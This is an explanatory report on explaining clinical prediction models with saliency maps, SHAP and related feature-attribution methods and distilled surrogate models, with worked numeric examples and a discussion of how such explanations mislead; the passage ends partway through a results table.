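# Saliency maps, feature attribution and distilled surrogates as explanations of clinical AI, and how they fail

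## What clinicians ask of an explanation, and the two ways of giving one

A clinical prediction model takes data about a patient and returns an estimate, usually a probability, such as the probability that a scan contains a tumour or that the patient will need intensive care within a day. Engineers train it on the records of earlier patients whose outcomes they know. Many such models are neural networks or large collections of decision trees, and a doctor can't usefully tell from their internal numbers why one patient scored 80% and another 20%. Explainable AI is the field that tries to supply the reason. In medicine, it often does so after the model is finished, and this report covers two ways of doing that. Feature attribution scores each input's contribution to one prediction. Distillation trains a simpler model, which people can read, to reproduce the outputs of the first.

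### A model with three kinds of input

A patient is admitted to a ward with pneumonia, and a model estimates the risk of respiratory failure, which may require a ventilator, within the next 24 hours. Its inputs are a chest X-ray, blood tests and the admitting doctor's note, each of which is a different modality, or kind of data. A separate part of the network turns each input into a list of numbers, and a final part combines the lists into a single risk estimate, in this case 80%.

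*Prospective evaluation of multimodal respiratory failure prediction* (2026) describes a similar model that combines chest X-rays with the electronic health record and adapts how it combines them to the patient's state. Another similar model, described in *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026), adds clinical notes to vital signs and blood tests. With the notes, the probability that the model ranks a patient who deteriorates above one who does not rose from 76.0% to 78.6%. This is an average across patients, so a doctor can't tell from it whether the note mattered for a particular patient.

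Engineers call such a model a black box even though anyone with the file can inspect every multiplication. There may be millions of them, and no single one stands for "white patch in the left lung" or "short of breath since Tuesday".

### What clinicians want to know

For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten intensive-care and emergency clinicians at a Toronto children's hospital. They asked the intensive-care doctors to imagine an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they did not expect to have one. The clinicians wanted to know which variables had driven the alarm and how certain the model was. They also wanted reasons they could give colleagues and patients, because they would have to justify what they did next.

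Most of the clinicians in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, an interview study on the computer reading of electrocardiograms (ECGs), did not particularly want to know how an algorithm reached its result so long as its accuracy was high. One of them, already overwhelmed with information, wanted "to know less". The demand for explanations seems to depend on disagreement, since *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, which pools many interview studies, found that people thought explanations especially crucial when the output differed from the clinician's own judgement.

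*To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) examines a case from Copenhagen, where software analyses emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a probable cardiac arrest without indicating which words triggered the alert. On past calls, the software had recognised more arrests than the dispatchers, and sooner. In a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts rarely acted on them, so they did not recognise significantly more arrests than dispatchers who received none. The software also raised many false alarms, so the trial does not show whether explanations would have helped.

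When clinicians get explanations, they tend to like attribution best. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, showed 39 nurses and physicians three kinds of explanation for a deterioration model: attribution scores, if-then rules, and counterfactuals, which show what change in the inputs would bring the prediction below the alarm threshold. On a scale from −2 to +2, agreement that the explanation had raised their trust averaged 0.54 for attribution, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. All five cases were synthetic patients whom the model rated high-risk, and an expert had checked that they looked high-risk. The study therefore could not measure whether explanations raised trust only when it was warranted.

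Article 13 of the EU's AI Act also requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*). Following an amendment, this requirement applies from December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2028 to systems built into products that EU safety law already covers.

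### Explaining afterwards, or building a readable model

For the pneumonia patient, feature attribution would produce a bar chart showing how much of the 80% came from blood oxygen and how much from the white-cell count, with a little subtracted for age. The best-known method is SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in cardiac surgery, surgical teams can use such a chart to discuss a single patient's predicted risk in their case meetings.

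A saliency map applies the same idea to an image. The method scores the pixels or regions of the X-ray and draws the scores over it as a heat map, with red where the contribution was large. *Explainable AI in Digestive Healthcare and Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* illustrates how endoscopists can use a saliency map to choose where to take a biopsy.

Distillation gives the doctor a simpler model to read instead of scores. Engineers feed the black box many patients, record its outputs, and train a small decision tree or rule list to match them. A hospital committee could read this surrogate before the model goes live and look for rules no doctor would accept. Some surrogates cover only cases similar to one patient's. LIME, the usual example, fits a simple formula to the black box's outputs for those cases. How closely any surrogate matches the original model has to be measured, and clinicians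 may find a simple one unhelpful. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed 15 German heart specialists and nurses a rule with two conditions for one patient's predicted heart failure crisis, and ten of them found it too simple to add much.

The alternative is to build a model that people can read from the start, such as a regression with a handful of weights, a short decision tree or a points score. The model is then its own explanation, so there is no gap between the two. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* presents a regression model for discharge decisions and tests whether SHAP could recover its known weights. SHAP did not come close. Part of any such mismatch may come from the comparison itself, since a weight describes the effect of a one-unit change, while a SHAP value describes one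 patient's departure from the average.

Readability also depends on the number of inputs. A person can read a regression on ten blood tests, but the same kind of formula is unreadable when its inputs are a million pixels. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, add that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" should be verified. Their example is attention, a set of weights inside many language models that researchers had treated as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on that view.

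### Three questions and one chart

Suppose the bar chart for the pneumonia patient has C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, at the top. A doctor may want to know three different things from it:

- What did the model use?
- Is this prediction right?
- What would happen if we changed this factor?

Attribution methods address what the model used, with varying success, but clinicians readily take the chart as an answer to their other questions too. In the interviews by Haas and colleagues, 14 of the 15 participants said that a SHAP chart helped them understand the prediction. Nine also found it useful for judging the prediction's accuracy, and four drew treatment steps from it. One cardiologist would have considered it when dosing medication. The model was a prototype trained on data from 118 patients, and its developers call it inadequate for clinical use.

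The bars cannot show whether 80% is right, because they divide up whatever number the model returns, correct or not. Accuracy has to be tested on patients whose outcomes are known. A chart can help indirectly by exposing an absurd reason, but a model that relies on an absurd reason can still be right. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, an essay from a British research group, shows a model that correctly labelled a brain scan as cancerous based on the patient's eyeball.

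The question closest to treatment is what would happen if a factor were changed. Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians’ needs and developers’ goals*, followed the design of a model that predicts loss of blood supply to the brain after a haemorrhage. The developers offered SHAP-style scores for each input. An attending physician replied that these were for mathematicians, and asked instead whether the risk would fall if the patient received mannitol, a drug that lowers pressure in the skull. The model could not be used to answer this because it had learned only which measurements go together with the outcome. Entering a lower creatinine value, for example, might lower the predicted risk without changing the patient's actual risk.

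Doctors can easily misread even how a model's own output would change. Günther and colleagues plot SHAP values for age from a heart disease model, for one patient and the 50 most similar ones. When they raised the patient's age and held everything else fixed, the predicted risk fell. The plotted values rise with age, however, so a doctor would naturally conclude that the model predicts a higher risk for this patient as he gets older. The plot for age leaves out the SHAP values of the other inputs, which also changed when his age was raised.

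### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish between an explanation's faithfulness and its plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. For clinicians, plausibility mostly means that the explanation matches what they would expect from medical knowledge.

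Radiographers often X-ray the sickest patients at the bedside with a portable machine, and the word "PORTABLE" may appear in the corner of the film. A network trained on such films can learn that the word predicts respiratory failure. This is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. In the chest X-ray example, if the 80% rested on this word but the heat map highlighted the inflamed lung, the map would be plausible to the radiologist but unfaithful. A map that highlighted the corner of the film would look implausible, but it would be faithful and more useful because it would reveal the shortcut. The eyeball in the brain scan is a real case of this sort, and developers now often remove the eyes and skull from such images before training.

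A doctor's approval therefore does not show that an explanation is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although none of the highlights reflected how the system worked. The same caution applies to localisation, the overlap between a heat map and the region an expert marked as diseased. Low overlap may mean that the map is bad, or that the map is good and the model relied on other parts of the image.

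Clinicians' disapproval of an explanation also proves little about whether it is faithful. The model in *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis* infers a patient's sex from an ECG, which doctors do not know how to do. Physicians found no clinically meaningful pattern in the areas its heat maps marked. The maps may have been unfaithful, or the model may have relied on something no physician has learned to look for, and the physicians' judgement alone cannot establish which.

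Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so there will always be a counterexample. The practical question is whether the method is faithful enough for a given model and kind of patient.

### Confounders, colliders and interventions

A faithful explanation may still mislead anyone who reads it as an account of the disease. The reasons are easiest to see in small diagrams with arrows from causes to effects.

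A confounder is a variable that influences both a feature and the outcome, and so makes them move together:

low potassium ← severe inflammation → gangrene of the gallbladder

The review *Artificial intelligence in gangrenous cholecystitis* discusses a study in which 87.7% of patients with gangrene had low potassium or sodium, compared with 48.1% of those without it. SHAP ranked this abnormality as important, and it may well have been important to the model's predictions. The review warns, however, that the severity of the disease could cause both the abnormality and the gangrene. If so, correcting the potassium will not help the gallbladder.

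A collider is a variable that two others cause:

pneumonia → admission to hospital ← hip fracture

Suppose that of 1,000 people in a town, 100 have pneumonia, 100 have a hip fracture and 10 have both, as expected by chance. The hospital admits all 190 people with either condition. Only 10 of the 100 inpatients with a fracture have pneumonia, compared with all 90 of those without one. A model trained only on inpatients will therefore treat a fracture as strong evidence against pneumonia, and an accurate attribution will give the fracture a large negative score, even though the two conditions are unrelated in the town as a whole.

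An intervention is an act that sets a variable from outside, whatever would normally have determined it. Vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure in sepsis, need a diagram with one more arrow:

severity of sepsis → vasopressor dose → death, and also severity of sepsis → death

Doctors give the highest vasopressor doses to the sickest patients, so a high dose is associated with death in hospital records. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of sepsis models, lists vasopressor dose among the predictors that may reflect severity or treatment. A model that predicts mortality should therefore raise its estimate when the dose is high. Learning what the drug does requires removing the influence of severity on dose, for instance by assigning doses at random in a trial. The drug's effect may be the opposite of the association in the records, so a doctor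 who cut the dose because it had a long bar in an attribution chart could kill the patient.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Much of the medical literature applies these methods without testing them. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 cardiac studies in which almost half did not evaluate their explanations, and only 11% used feedback from health professionals.

The available evidence is of several kinds, which can settle different questions. A mathematical proof holds for every model that meets its assumptions, so it can rule out a reading of a chart, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in hospitals. Case reports of real models that learned the wrong relation show that this happens, but not how often. To measure rates, researchers run controlled tests in which they plant a shortcut in the data, scramble the model or delete an input, and then check whether the explanation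 responds as it should. These tests are the most direct check of faithfulness, but they are somewhat artificial.

None of that shows how doctors use heat maps. Experiments compare clinicians' decisions with and without explanations. Ideally they include cases where the model is wrong, but they usually take place on a screen, away from the ward. Observational studies follow clinicians on the ward, but hospitals introduce explanations along with new software, training and staffing, so the effect of the explanations is hard to isolate.

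## How attribution scores and saliency maps are computed

Most attribution methods compare a model's output for a patient with its output after some change to the data. They differ in what they change and by how much, so two methods can produce different charts for the same patient even when both are computed correctly.

A model small enough to check by hand makes this easier to follow. It estimates the risk of respiratory failure from fever (F) and low blood oxygen (O), each of which is 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not:

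risk = 0.1 + 0.2F + 0.1O + 0.3FO

A patient with neither fever nor low oxygen has a risk of 0.1. Fever alone raises it to 0.3, and low oxygen alone raises it to 0.2. Adding those two increases together would give a risk of 0.4, but the patient in this example has both and a risk of 0.7. An attribution method has to divide the extra 0.3 between fever and low oxygen, although neither produces it alone.

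### The plain gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input increases slightly and the others stay fixed:

scoreᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

Here f is the model and xᵢ is the patient's value for input i. A gradient map of an X-ray takes little computation, because one backward pass through the network gives every pixel a score. Engineers already compute similar derivatives to train a network. Many maps show only the size of the gradient and drop its sign. If F and O may take any value between 0 and 1, the gradient for the example patient is 0.5 for fever and 0.4 for low oxygen. These are rates, and they need not add up to the prediction.

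*Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2022) cites a comparison of five gradient-based methods on endoscopic images of early cancer, in which the plain gradient agreed best with the areas doctors had outlined. This comparison measured localisation, not faithfulness.

A gradient measures only how a model's output responds to small changes around the patient's actual values. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a model with one input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input does and then stays flat. When the input is 2, the gradient is zero, although only that input could have raised the output. Similarly, if a clinical model's predicted risk stops rising above some level of C-reactive protein, a patient above that level gets a score of zero for it, even if it is the most abnormal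 blood test in the record.

### Integrated gradients

To get past the flat stretch, Sundararajan and colleagues add up the gradients along a straight line that starts at a reference and ends at the patient. The reference, r, holds the values that stand in for absent inputs, such as an entirely black image:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(r + α(x − r))/∂xᵢ dα

The model's input moves from the reference at α = 0 to the patient's data at α = 1. In practice, software computes the gradient at 20 to 300 evenly spaced points on this line, averages the results, and multiplies each feature's average by the difference between the patient's value and the reference value. The scores add up to f(x) − f(r), a property called completeness, so each score is a share of the difference between the patient's prediction and the reference's.

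Suppose the reference for the small model is a patient with neither finding. Along the line, the gradient for fever rises from 0.2 to 0.5, averaging 0.35, and the gradient for low oxygen rises from 0.1 to 0.4, averaging 0.25. The two averages add up to 0.6, the difference between the model's output for the patient being explained (0.7) and its output for the reference (0.1).

Sundararajan and colleagues used the method on a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from photographs of the eye. With a black image as the reference, the scores in their example were concentrated on a few spots that looked like lesions. The scores were positive around the edges of the spots and negative inside, so the researchers concluded that the network focuses on a lesion's boundary. They compared the map with lesions a person can see, which tests whether the map is plausible.

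With a black reference, a pixel that is already black scores zero however the network used it, because xᵢ − rᵢ is zero. Air looks black on a chest X-ray. If a lung has collapsed and air fills the space around it, the darkest part of that space can score close to zero even if the network relied on it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, describes other references, including a blurred copy of the image, the average image, and a large sample of training images whose results the software averages. Each may produce a different map of the same X-ray.

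### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on a layer inside the network instead of on the pixels. A convolutional network, a common kind for images, passes the image through layers of small filters. Each filter in the last of these layers produces a coarse grid of numbers, called an activation map, that records where the filter responded. For an image 224 pixels wide, the grid may be only 7 cells wide, so that each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels. Grad-CAM adds the grids together, with a weight for each:

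map(u, v) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(u, v))

wₖ = the average of ∂f/∂Aₖ(u, v) over all cells

Aₖ(u, v) is the response of filter k in the cell at position (u, v). The weight wₖ is positive if a stronger response from that filter would raise the score for the diagnosis, and negative if it would lower it. Suppose two filters have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where they respond with 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A cell where they respond with 1 and 5 gets 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.5, which the formula sets to zero. The software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image and colours it.

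Several features of the finished picture therefore come from the method. Enlarging the map gives red patches their smooth outlines, and setting negative values to zero removes evidence against the diagnosis. The values also do not add up to the prediction. Software commonly rescales each map so that its highest value is red, so a vivid patch can appear on an X-ray in which the network detected hardly any sign of disease.

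Grad-CAM averages each filter's gradients across the feature map, so it gives the filter the same weight everywhere, even though the filter may matter to the diagnosis in only one corner of the image. Sarpong and Commey describe a variant, HiResCAM, that multiplies each cell of the feature map by its own gradient to avoid this problem.

Wang, Song and Wang (2026) report in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* that anaesthesia researchers use Grad-CAM for models that work from images. Jin and colleagues included it among the 16 methods they applied to a network that grades gliomas, a type of brain tumour, from four MRI sequences. However, a network that stacks the sequences as one input has already mixed them by the layer Grad-CAM uses.

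### Occlusion and LIME

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the network. The software covers a patch of the image, for example with a grey square, runs the model again, and records how far the output falls:

score of patch p = f(x) − f(x with p covered)

It then moves the square and repeats this until it has covered the whole image. Each patch's score is the change in the output when that patch is missing and everything else is present.

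In the small model, removing fever lowers the risk from 0.7 to 0.2, and removing low oxygen lowers it to 0.3, so the scores are 0.5 and 0.4. They add up to 0.9, although the patient's risk is only 0.6 above that of someone with neither finding, because occlusion includes the joint 0.3 in both scores. Scores can also be too low when two patches of an image carry the same information. If both lungs show pneumonia and either is enough for the diagnosis, covering one changes little, so both may get scores near zero.

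LIME creates the similar cases for its simple formula by removing many different combinations of inputs. For an image, it first divides the picture into regions of similar pixels and replaces each removed region with an average of its neighbours. For a doctor's note, it removes words. A list z records which pieces remain, with 1 for present and 0 for removed. LIME then looks for a linear formula g that comes close to the model's outputs:

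g(z) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ, chosen to minimise Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the model's output for the altered input, π(z) gives more weight to altered inputs closer to the original patient's, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps the formula short. The score of piece i is its coefficient φᵢ, which estimates how much the piece adds to the output for inputs similar to this patient's.

The coefficients depend on how similarity to the patient is weighted. Suppose the example patient has a weight of 1, each version with one finding removed has a weight of 1/2, and the version with both removed has a weight of 1/4. Without a penalty, the best-fitting formula is −0.03 + 0.40F + 0.30O. With equal weights for all four versions, the coefficients become 0.35 and 0.25. The first formula gives 0.67 for the patient instead of the model's 0.70, because no straight-line formula can reproduce the joint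 effect of fever and low oxygen. Jin and colleagues included both occlusion and LIME in their work on gliomas.

### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP is based on a game-theory rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Ponce‐Bobadilla, Schmitt and colleagues (2024), in *Practical guide to SHAP analysis*, explain the rule with three drugs that together help 90% of patients. Drug A helps 40% when given alone. It adds 20 percentage points to drug B, 5 to drug C, and 10 to B and C combined. If the drugs are added in random order, A comes first a third of the time, last a third of the time, and second, after B or after C, a sixth of the time each. Its average contribution is 40/3 + 20/6 + 5/6 + 10/3, or 20.8 percentage points. The same calculation gives 33.3 for B and 35.8 for C, and the three contributions add up to 90.

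For a model, the players are the inputs and the payout is the prediction:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. Here d is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S have the patient's values. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before i in a random order, and the second is what input i adds to S. A Shapley value is therefore an average contribution, in the units of the prediction. Ponce‐Bobadilla and colleagues trained a model of blood pressure in which the Shapley values for age had an average size of 5.86 mm Hg.

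Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which brought Shapley values into wide use for explaining models. They considered all methods that, like LIME, explain a prediction by adding up one score per input, and proved that only Shapley values have three properties at once:

- The scores add up to the prediction, starting from a base value.
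- An absent input gets a score of zero.
- If the model changes so that an input contributes more, or the same, in every combination, its score does not fall.

They also showed that LIME's procedure yields Shapley values if the penalty is zero and the weights π(z) take a particular form. However, the proof does not specify how to compute v(S). Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so someone has to choose what to put in their place, and each choice gives a different set of Shapley values.

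The other difficulty is computing time, because ten inputs have 1,024 combinations and 20 have more than a million. Kernel SHAP, the version based on LIME's procedure, therefore tests only a sample of them. For models built from decision trees, Tree SHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values quickly.

### One patient, two references

For the patient with fever and low oxygen, the obvious reference is someone with neither. Another common choice is to use the population as the reference. The software then replaces an absent input with values from many other patients and averages the outputs. Suppose 50% of the population has a fever, 20% has low oxygen, and the two are independent. If the software keeps the patient's fever value and draws oxygen values from the population, the model returns 0.7 for 20% of the draws and 0.3 for the rest, an average of 0.38. The other values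 of v(S) are calculated the same way.

| Inputs that keep the patient's values | Output, reference with neither finding | Output, population reference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Fever | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Low oxygen | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With the first reference, fever adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.35. Low oxygen adds 0.10 or 0.40, which gives 0.25. Both values match the integrated gradients. With the population reference, fever adds 0.13 or 0.25, which gives 0.19, and low oxygen adds 0.20 or 0.32, which gives 0.26. Fever now ranks below low oxygen instead of above it, although the model, the patient and the predicted risk are the same.

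Fever's attribution drops because half the population has fever, so having it does less to set this patient apart. Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities of Shapley values in a Clinical Context*, show the same effect in a model of cardiovascular disease that adds a cholesterol measure to a blood sugar measure. For a patient with a value of zero on both, and population averages of 0.5 for cholesterol and 1.5 for blood sugar, the Shapley values are −0.5 and −1.5, even though the model gives the two measures equal weight.

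Both references are valid, and the choice depends on what the doctor wants to know. Explaining why a patient's risk is higher than a healthy person's requires the reference with neither finding, while explaining why it is higher than that of other patients on the ward requires the ward's population. In intensive care, where most patients may have low oxygen, a population reference could shrink the bar for low oxygen almost to nothing. A chart with no stated reference is therefore hard to interpret.

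### When inputs are correlated

Fever and low oxygen were independent in that calculation, but clinical measurements seldom are. Software can fill in absent inputs in two ways. Marginal (or interventional) filling-in draws them from the population regardless of the patient's other values. Conditional filling-in draws them only from patients who share the values that remain. The two methods give the same scores when the inputs are independent.

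Suppose that 50% of the population still has a fever and 20% has low oxygen, but everyone with low oxygen also has a fever. The average prediction is now 0.28, which leaves 0.42 to divide. Independent filling-in assigns 0.175 to fever and 0.245 to low oxygen. It does this by running the model on patients with low oxygen and no fever, who don't exist in this population. The model returns 0.2 for them, but its training data included no such patients, so that number is an extrapolation that nobody has checked.

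Conditional filling-in avoids these impossible patients. When oxygen is known to be low, the software always fills in a fever, so the prediction is already 0.7 and adding fever doesn't change it. Fever's score falls to 0.09 and low oxygen's rises to 0.33. Fever has the larger coefficient in the model, but low oxygen gets most of the credit because it also implies a fever.

Conditional filling-in can even give a nonzero score to an input the model ignores. Ter-Minassian and colleagues imagine a model that recommends surgery to all men and no women, in a population where men are more often eligible for it. Suppose half the patients are men, and 80% of men and 40% of women are eligible. For an eligible man, independent filling-in gives eligibility a score of zero, which is correct because the model ignores it. Conditional filling-in gives it 0.08, because an eligible patient is more likely to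 be a man. The chart then makes the model look fairer than it is. If the records come from patients who share a collider, such as hospital admission, the scores also reflect the associations that admission creates.

Independent filling-in can also give a feature a score of zero when the model uses it unfairly. If a model offers surgery only to eligible men, but everyone in the reference population is male, sex gets a score of zero because the software never runs the model on a woman.

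Researchers disagree about which way is better. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend independent filling-in for almost all purposes, because conditional filling-in confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues prefer conditional filling-in for risk management, because independent filling-in tests the model on combinations of values that never occur. The surgery example supports using independent filling-in to check what a model computes, provided the model behaves sensibly on unusual combinations. Ter-Minassian and colleagues recommend a causal version for doctors who must justify a decision, in which known causes always enter before their effects. This version needs a causal diagram, and an incorrect one can produce a wrong explanation.

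Two charts labelled "SHAP" may use different methods of filling in missing inputs. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional filling-in, but to make the computation manageable they approximate them by assuming that the inputs are independent. Tree SHAP has a version of each method.

### Low blood oxygen during surgery

*Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2018) describes an early clinical use of these ideas. Its system, Prescience, estimates the risk that a patient's blood oxygen will fall to 92% or lower within the next five minutes. The data came from 53,126 procedures at two hospitals, and the model, a large collection of decision trees, used 3,905 features.

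Prescience displays its Shapley values as factors that multiply the odds. In one example, the patient's odds of low oxygen were 2.4 times the typical odds. A normal pulse multiplied the odds by 0.75, a small volume of air per breath by 1.4, a high body mass index by 1.9, and all other features combined by 1.2. The factors multiply because the system computes its scores on the logarithm of the odds, where they can be added without pushing the probability above 100%.

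The researchers treated all features from one monitor signal as a single player, so credit was not divided among the averages of recent blood oxygen over different periods. This removes one problem with correlated inputs, but correlations between different signals remain. The system filled in absent features from 20 typical records that summarised the whole dataset, independently of the values of the features that were present.

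To check the scores, Lundberg and colleagues replaced one group of features at a time with values from other patients and measured the change in the output. This change accounted for 92% of the variation in the scores for exhaled carbon dioxide and 81% for the concentration of inhaled oxygen. Like the scoring method, the check fills in values independently, so it supports the computation but does not test the choice of reference.

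Five anaesthetists then made predictions from recorded operations, with help from Prescience on about half of the cases. Given one moment before a drop in oxygen and one without a drop, they ranked the first as riskier 66% of the time without help and 78% with it. Prescience alone did so 81% of the time. When the doctors moved away from its estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. When they had help, they always saw the risk estimate and the explanation together, so the improvement may have come entirely from the estimate.

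About 20% of the risk prediction came from drugs and settings that anaesthetists control, and Lundberg and colleagues infer from this that a large portion of the predicted events may be preventable. Attribution scores don't justify that inference, because a drug dose or setting can predict a bad outcome without causing it, as a vasopressor dose can in sepsis. In this model, estimated risk rose at high concentrations of inhaled oxygen, and the researchers acknowledge that confounding could explain the rise.

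SHAP has since become the dominant explanation method for prediction models in anaesthesia, according to Wang and colleagues, but hospitals have mostly not adopted these models at the bedside.

### Four models of heart attack

The same attribution method can rank inputs differently depending on the model, even when the dataset is the same. In *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) used data from 1,500 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database, to train four kinds of model to distinguish people with a heart attack from those without. All four models (a decision tree, a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a boosted collection of trees) used the same ten variables and had similar accuracy.

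The models' SHAP rankings differed. Body mass index ranked last in the decision tree and the logistic regression, seventh in the support vector machine, and third in the boosted trees. The ranks of alcohol consumption and waist-to-hip ratio also varied between models. Some of these differences mean little, because the last five variables in the decision tree all had scores close to zero, so small changes in the scores could easily reorder them.

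With LIME, even the direction of a feature's contribution changed between models. For one participant, alcohol consumption counted towards a prediction of heart attack in the logistic regression and the support vector machine, but against it in the two tree models. Body mass index counted towards that prediction only in the boosted trees.

If two models use body mass index differently, faithful explanations of them should differ too, so these differences do not show that SHAP or LIME failed. But a researcher who trained only the boosted trees might report that body mass index is a leading factor in heart attacks, while one who trained only the decision tree would report that it hardly matters. Comparing the models' accuracy would give no reason to prefer either conclusion.

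Correlation between the variables is a likely reason. When body mass index and high cholesterol carry overlapping information, one model can rely mostly on the first and another on the second, and both can predict equally well. Salih and colleagues argue that a variable with a real link to heart attacks can then get a low score because another variable has already supplied the same information. They demonstrated this with a survey of 500 airline passengers and did not isolate the effect in the heart data. They repeatedly removed the top-ranked variable and retrained the model to see how the other rankings changed. After this correction for correlation, ease of online booking rose from fifteenth place to fifth.

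## Distillation into a readable surrogate, and how closely surrogates match

A SHAP chart explains one prediction, so a committee that wants to know how a model treats patients in general has to read many charts. A surrogate is a single model that covers all the predictions.

### Fitting a surrogate and measuring its fidelity

The procedure has four steps:

1. Gather the inputs of many patients, with or without their outcomes.
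2. Run the original model on each patient and keep its output.
3. Fit a readable model to those outputs, with a limit on its size.
4. Compare the outputs of the two models, preferably on new patients.

Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write the third step as a trade-off:

choose g to minimise L(g, h) + λR(g)

Here h is the original model and g is the surrogate. L measures how much their outputs differ, R measures the surrogate's size, and λ sets how much size counts. Raising λ makes the surrogate shorter but makes it match the original less closely. If λ is small, the surrogate may be too long to read.

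Engineers usually train the surrogate on the original model's soft scores (probabilities such as 0.80) instead of rounding them to "high risk" or "low risk". Rounding would put patients with scores of 0.51 and 0.99 in the same class, so the surrogate could not learn that the model scored them very differently.

The readable model may be a decision tree, which sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no conditions; a rule list, where the first rule that fits the patient gives the answer; or an additive model, which adds up one contribution per input and sometimes a few for pairs of inputs. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) also describes regional surrogates, which divide patients into groups and fit a separate simple formula in each. These fall between a global surrogate, which covers everyone, and a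 local one such as LIME.

For numerical outputs, the usual measure of fidelity is R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(hᵢ − gᵢ)² / Σ(hᵢ − h̄)²

Here hᵢ is the original model's output for patient i, gᵢ is the surrogate's output for the same patient, and h̄ is the original model's average output. An R² of 1 means the two models' outputs are identical. An R² of 0 means the surrogate comes no closer to the original model's outputs than using h̄ for every patient would. For yes-or-no outputs, researchers usually report the percentage of patients on whom the two models agree.

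The small model of fever and low oxygen shows how these measures behave. As before, 50% of the population has a fever, 20% has low oxygen, and the two are independent. The best tree with a single split divides patients by fever and gives each group its average risk. A second tree also splits the patients with fever by whether they have low oxygen.

| Patient | Share of population | Original model | Tree with one split | Tree with two splits |
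|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither finding | 40% | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Low oxygen only | 10% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Fever only | 40% | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Both | 10% | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.70 |

R² is 0.55 for the first tree and 0.97 for the second. If the ward treats any risk above 0.5 as high, the first tree misses every patient the model rates as high-risk. It still agrees with the model on 90% of patients, because the high-risk patients are only 10% of the population.

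### Boosted trees that imitate a deep network

*Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain* (Che, Purushotham and colleagues, 2015) was an early application of distillation to intensive care. The data covered 398 children on ventilators at Children's Hospital Los Angeles. The inputs were 27 fixed features, such as the diagnosis on admission, and 21 features recorded daily for four days, which made 109 inputs after the researchers dropped two that were always zero. One task was to predict which children would die within 60 days; 80 of them did.

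The researchers first trained several deep networks on the outcomes, then tried two ways of producing scores to imitate. In the shorter pipeline, they used the network's own soft scores. In the longer one, they trained a logistic regression to predict death from the values in the network's last hidden layer, and used the regression's scores. In both pipelines, boosted trees then learned to reproduce the scores from the original inputs. Boosted trees are a sequence of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and their outputs add up to the prediction.

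The results for mortality are given below as AUC, the probability that a model ranks a child who died above one who survived.

| Model | AUC for death within 60 days |
|---|---|
| Deep networks, including those with a logistic regression on top | 0.73 to 0.77 |
| Boosted trees trained on outcomes | 0.72 |
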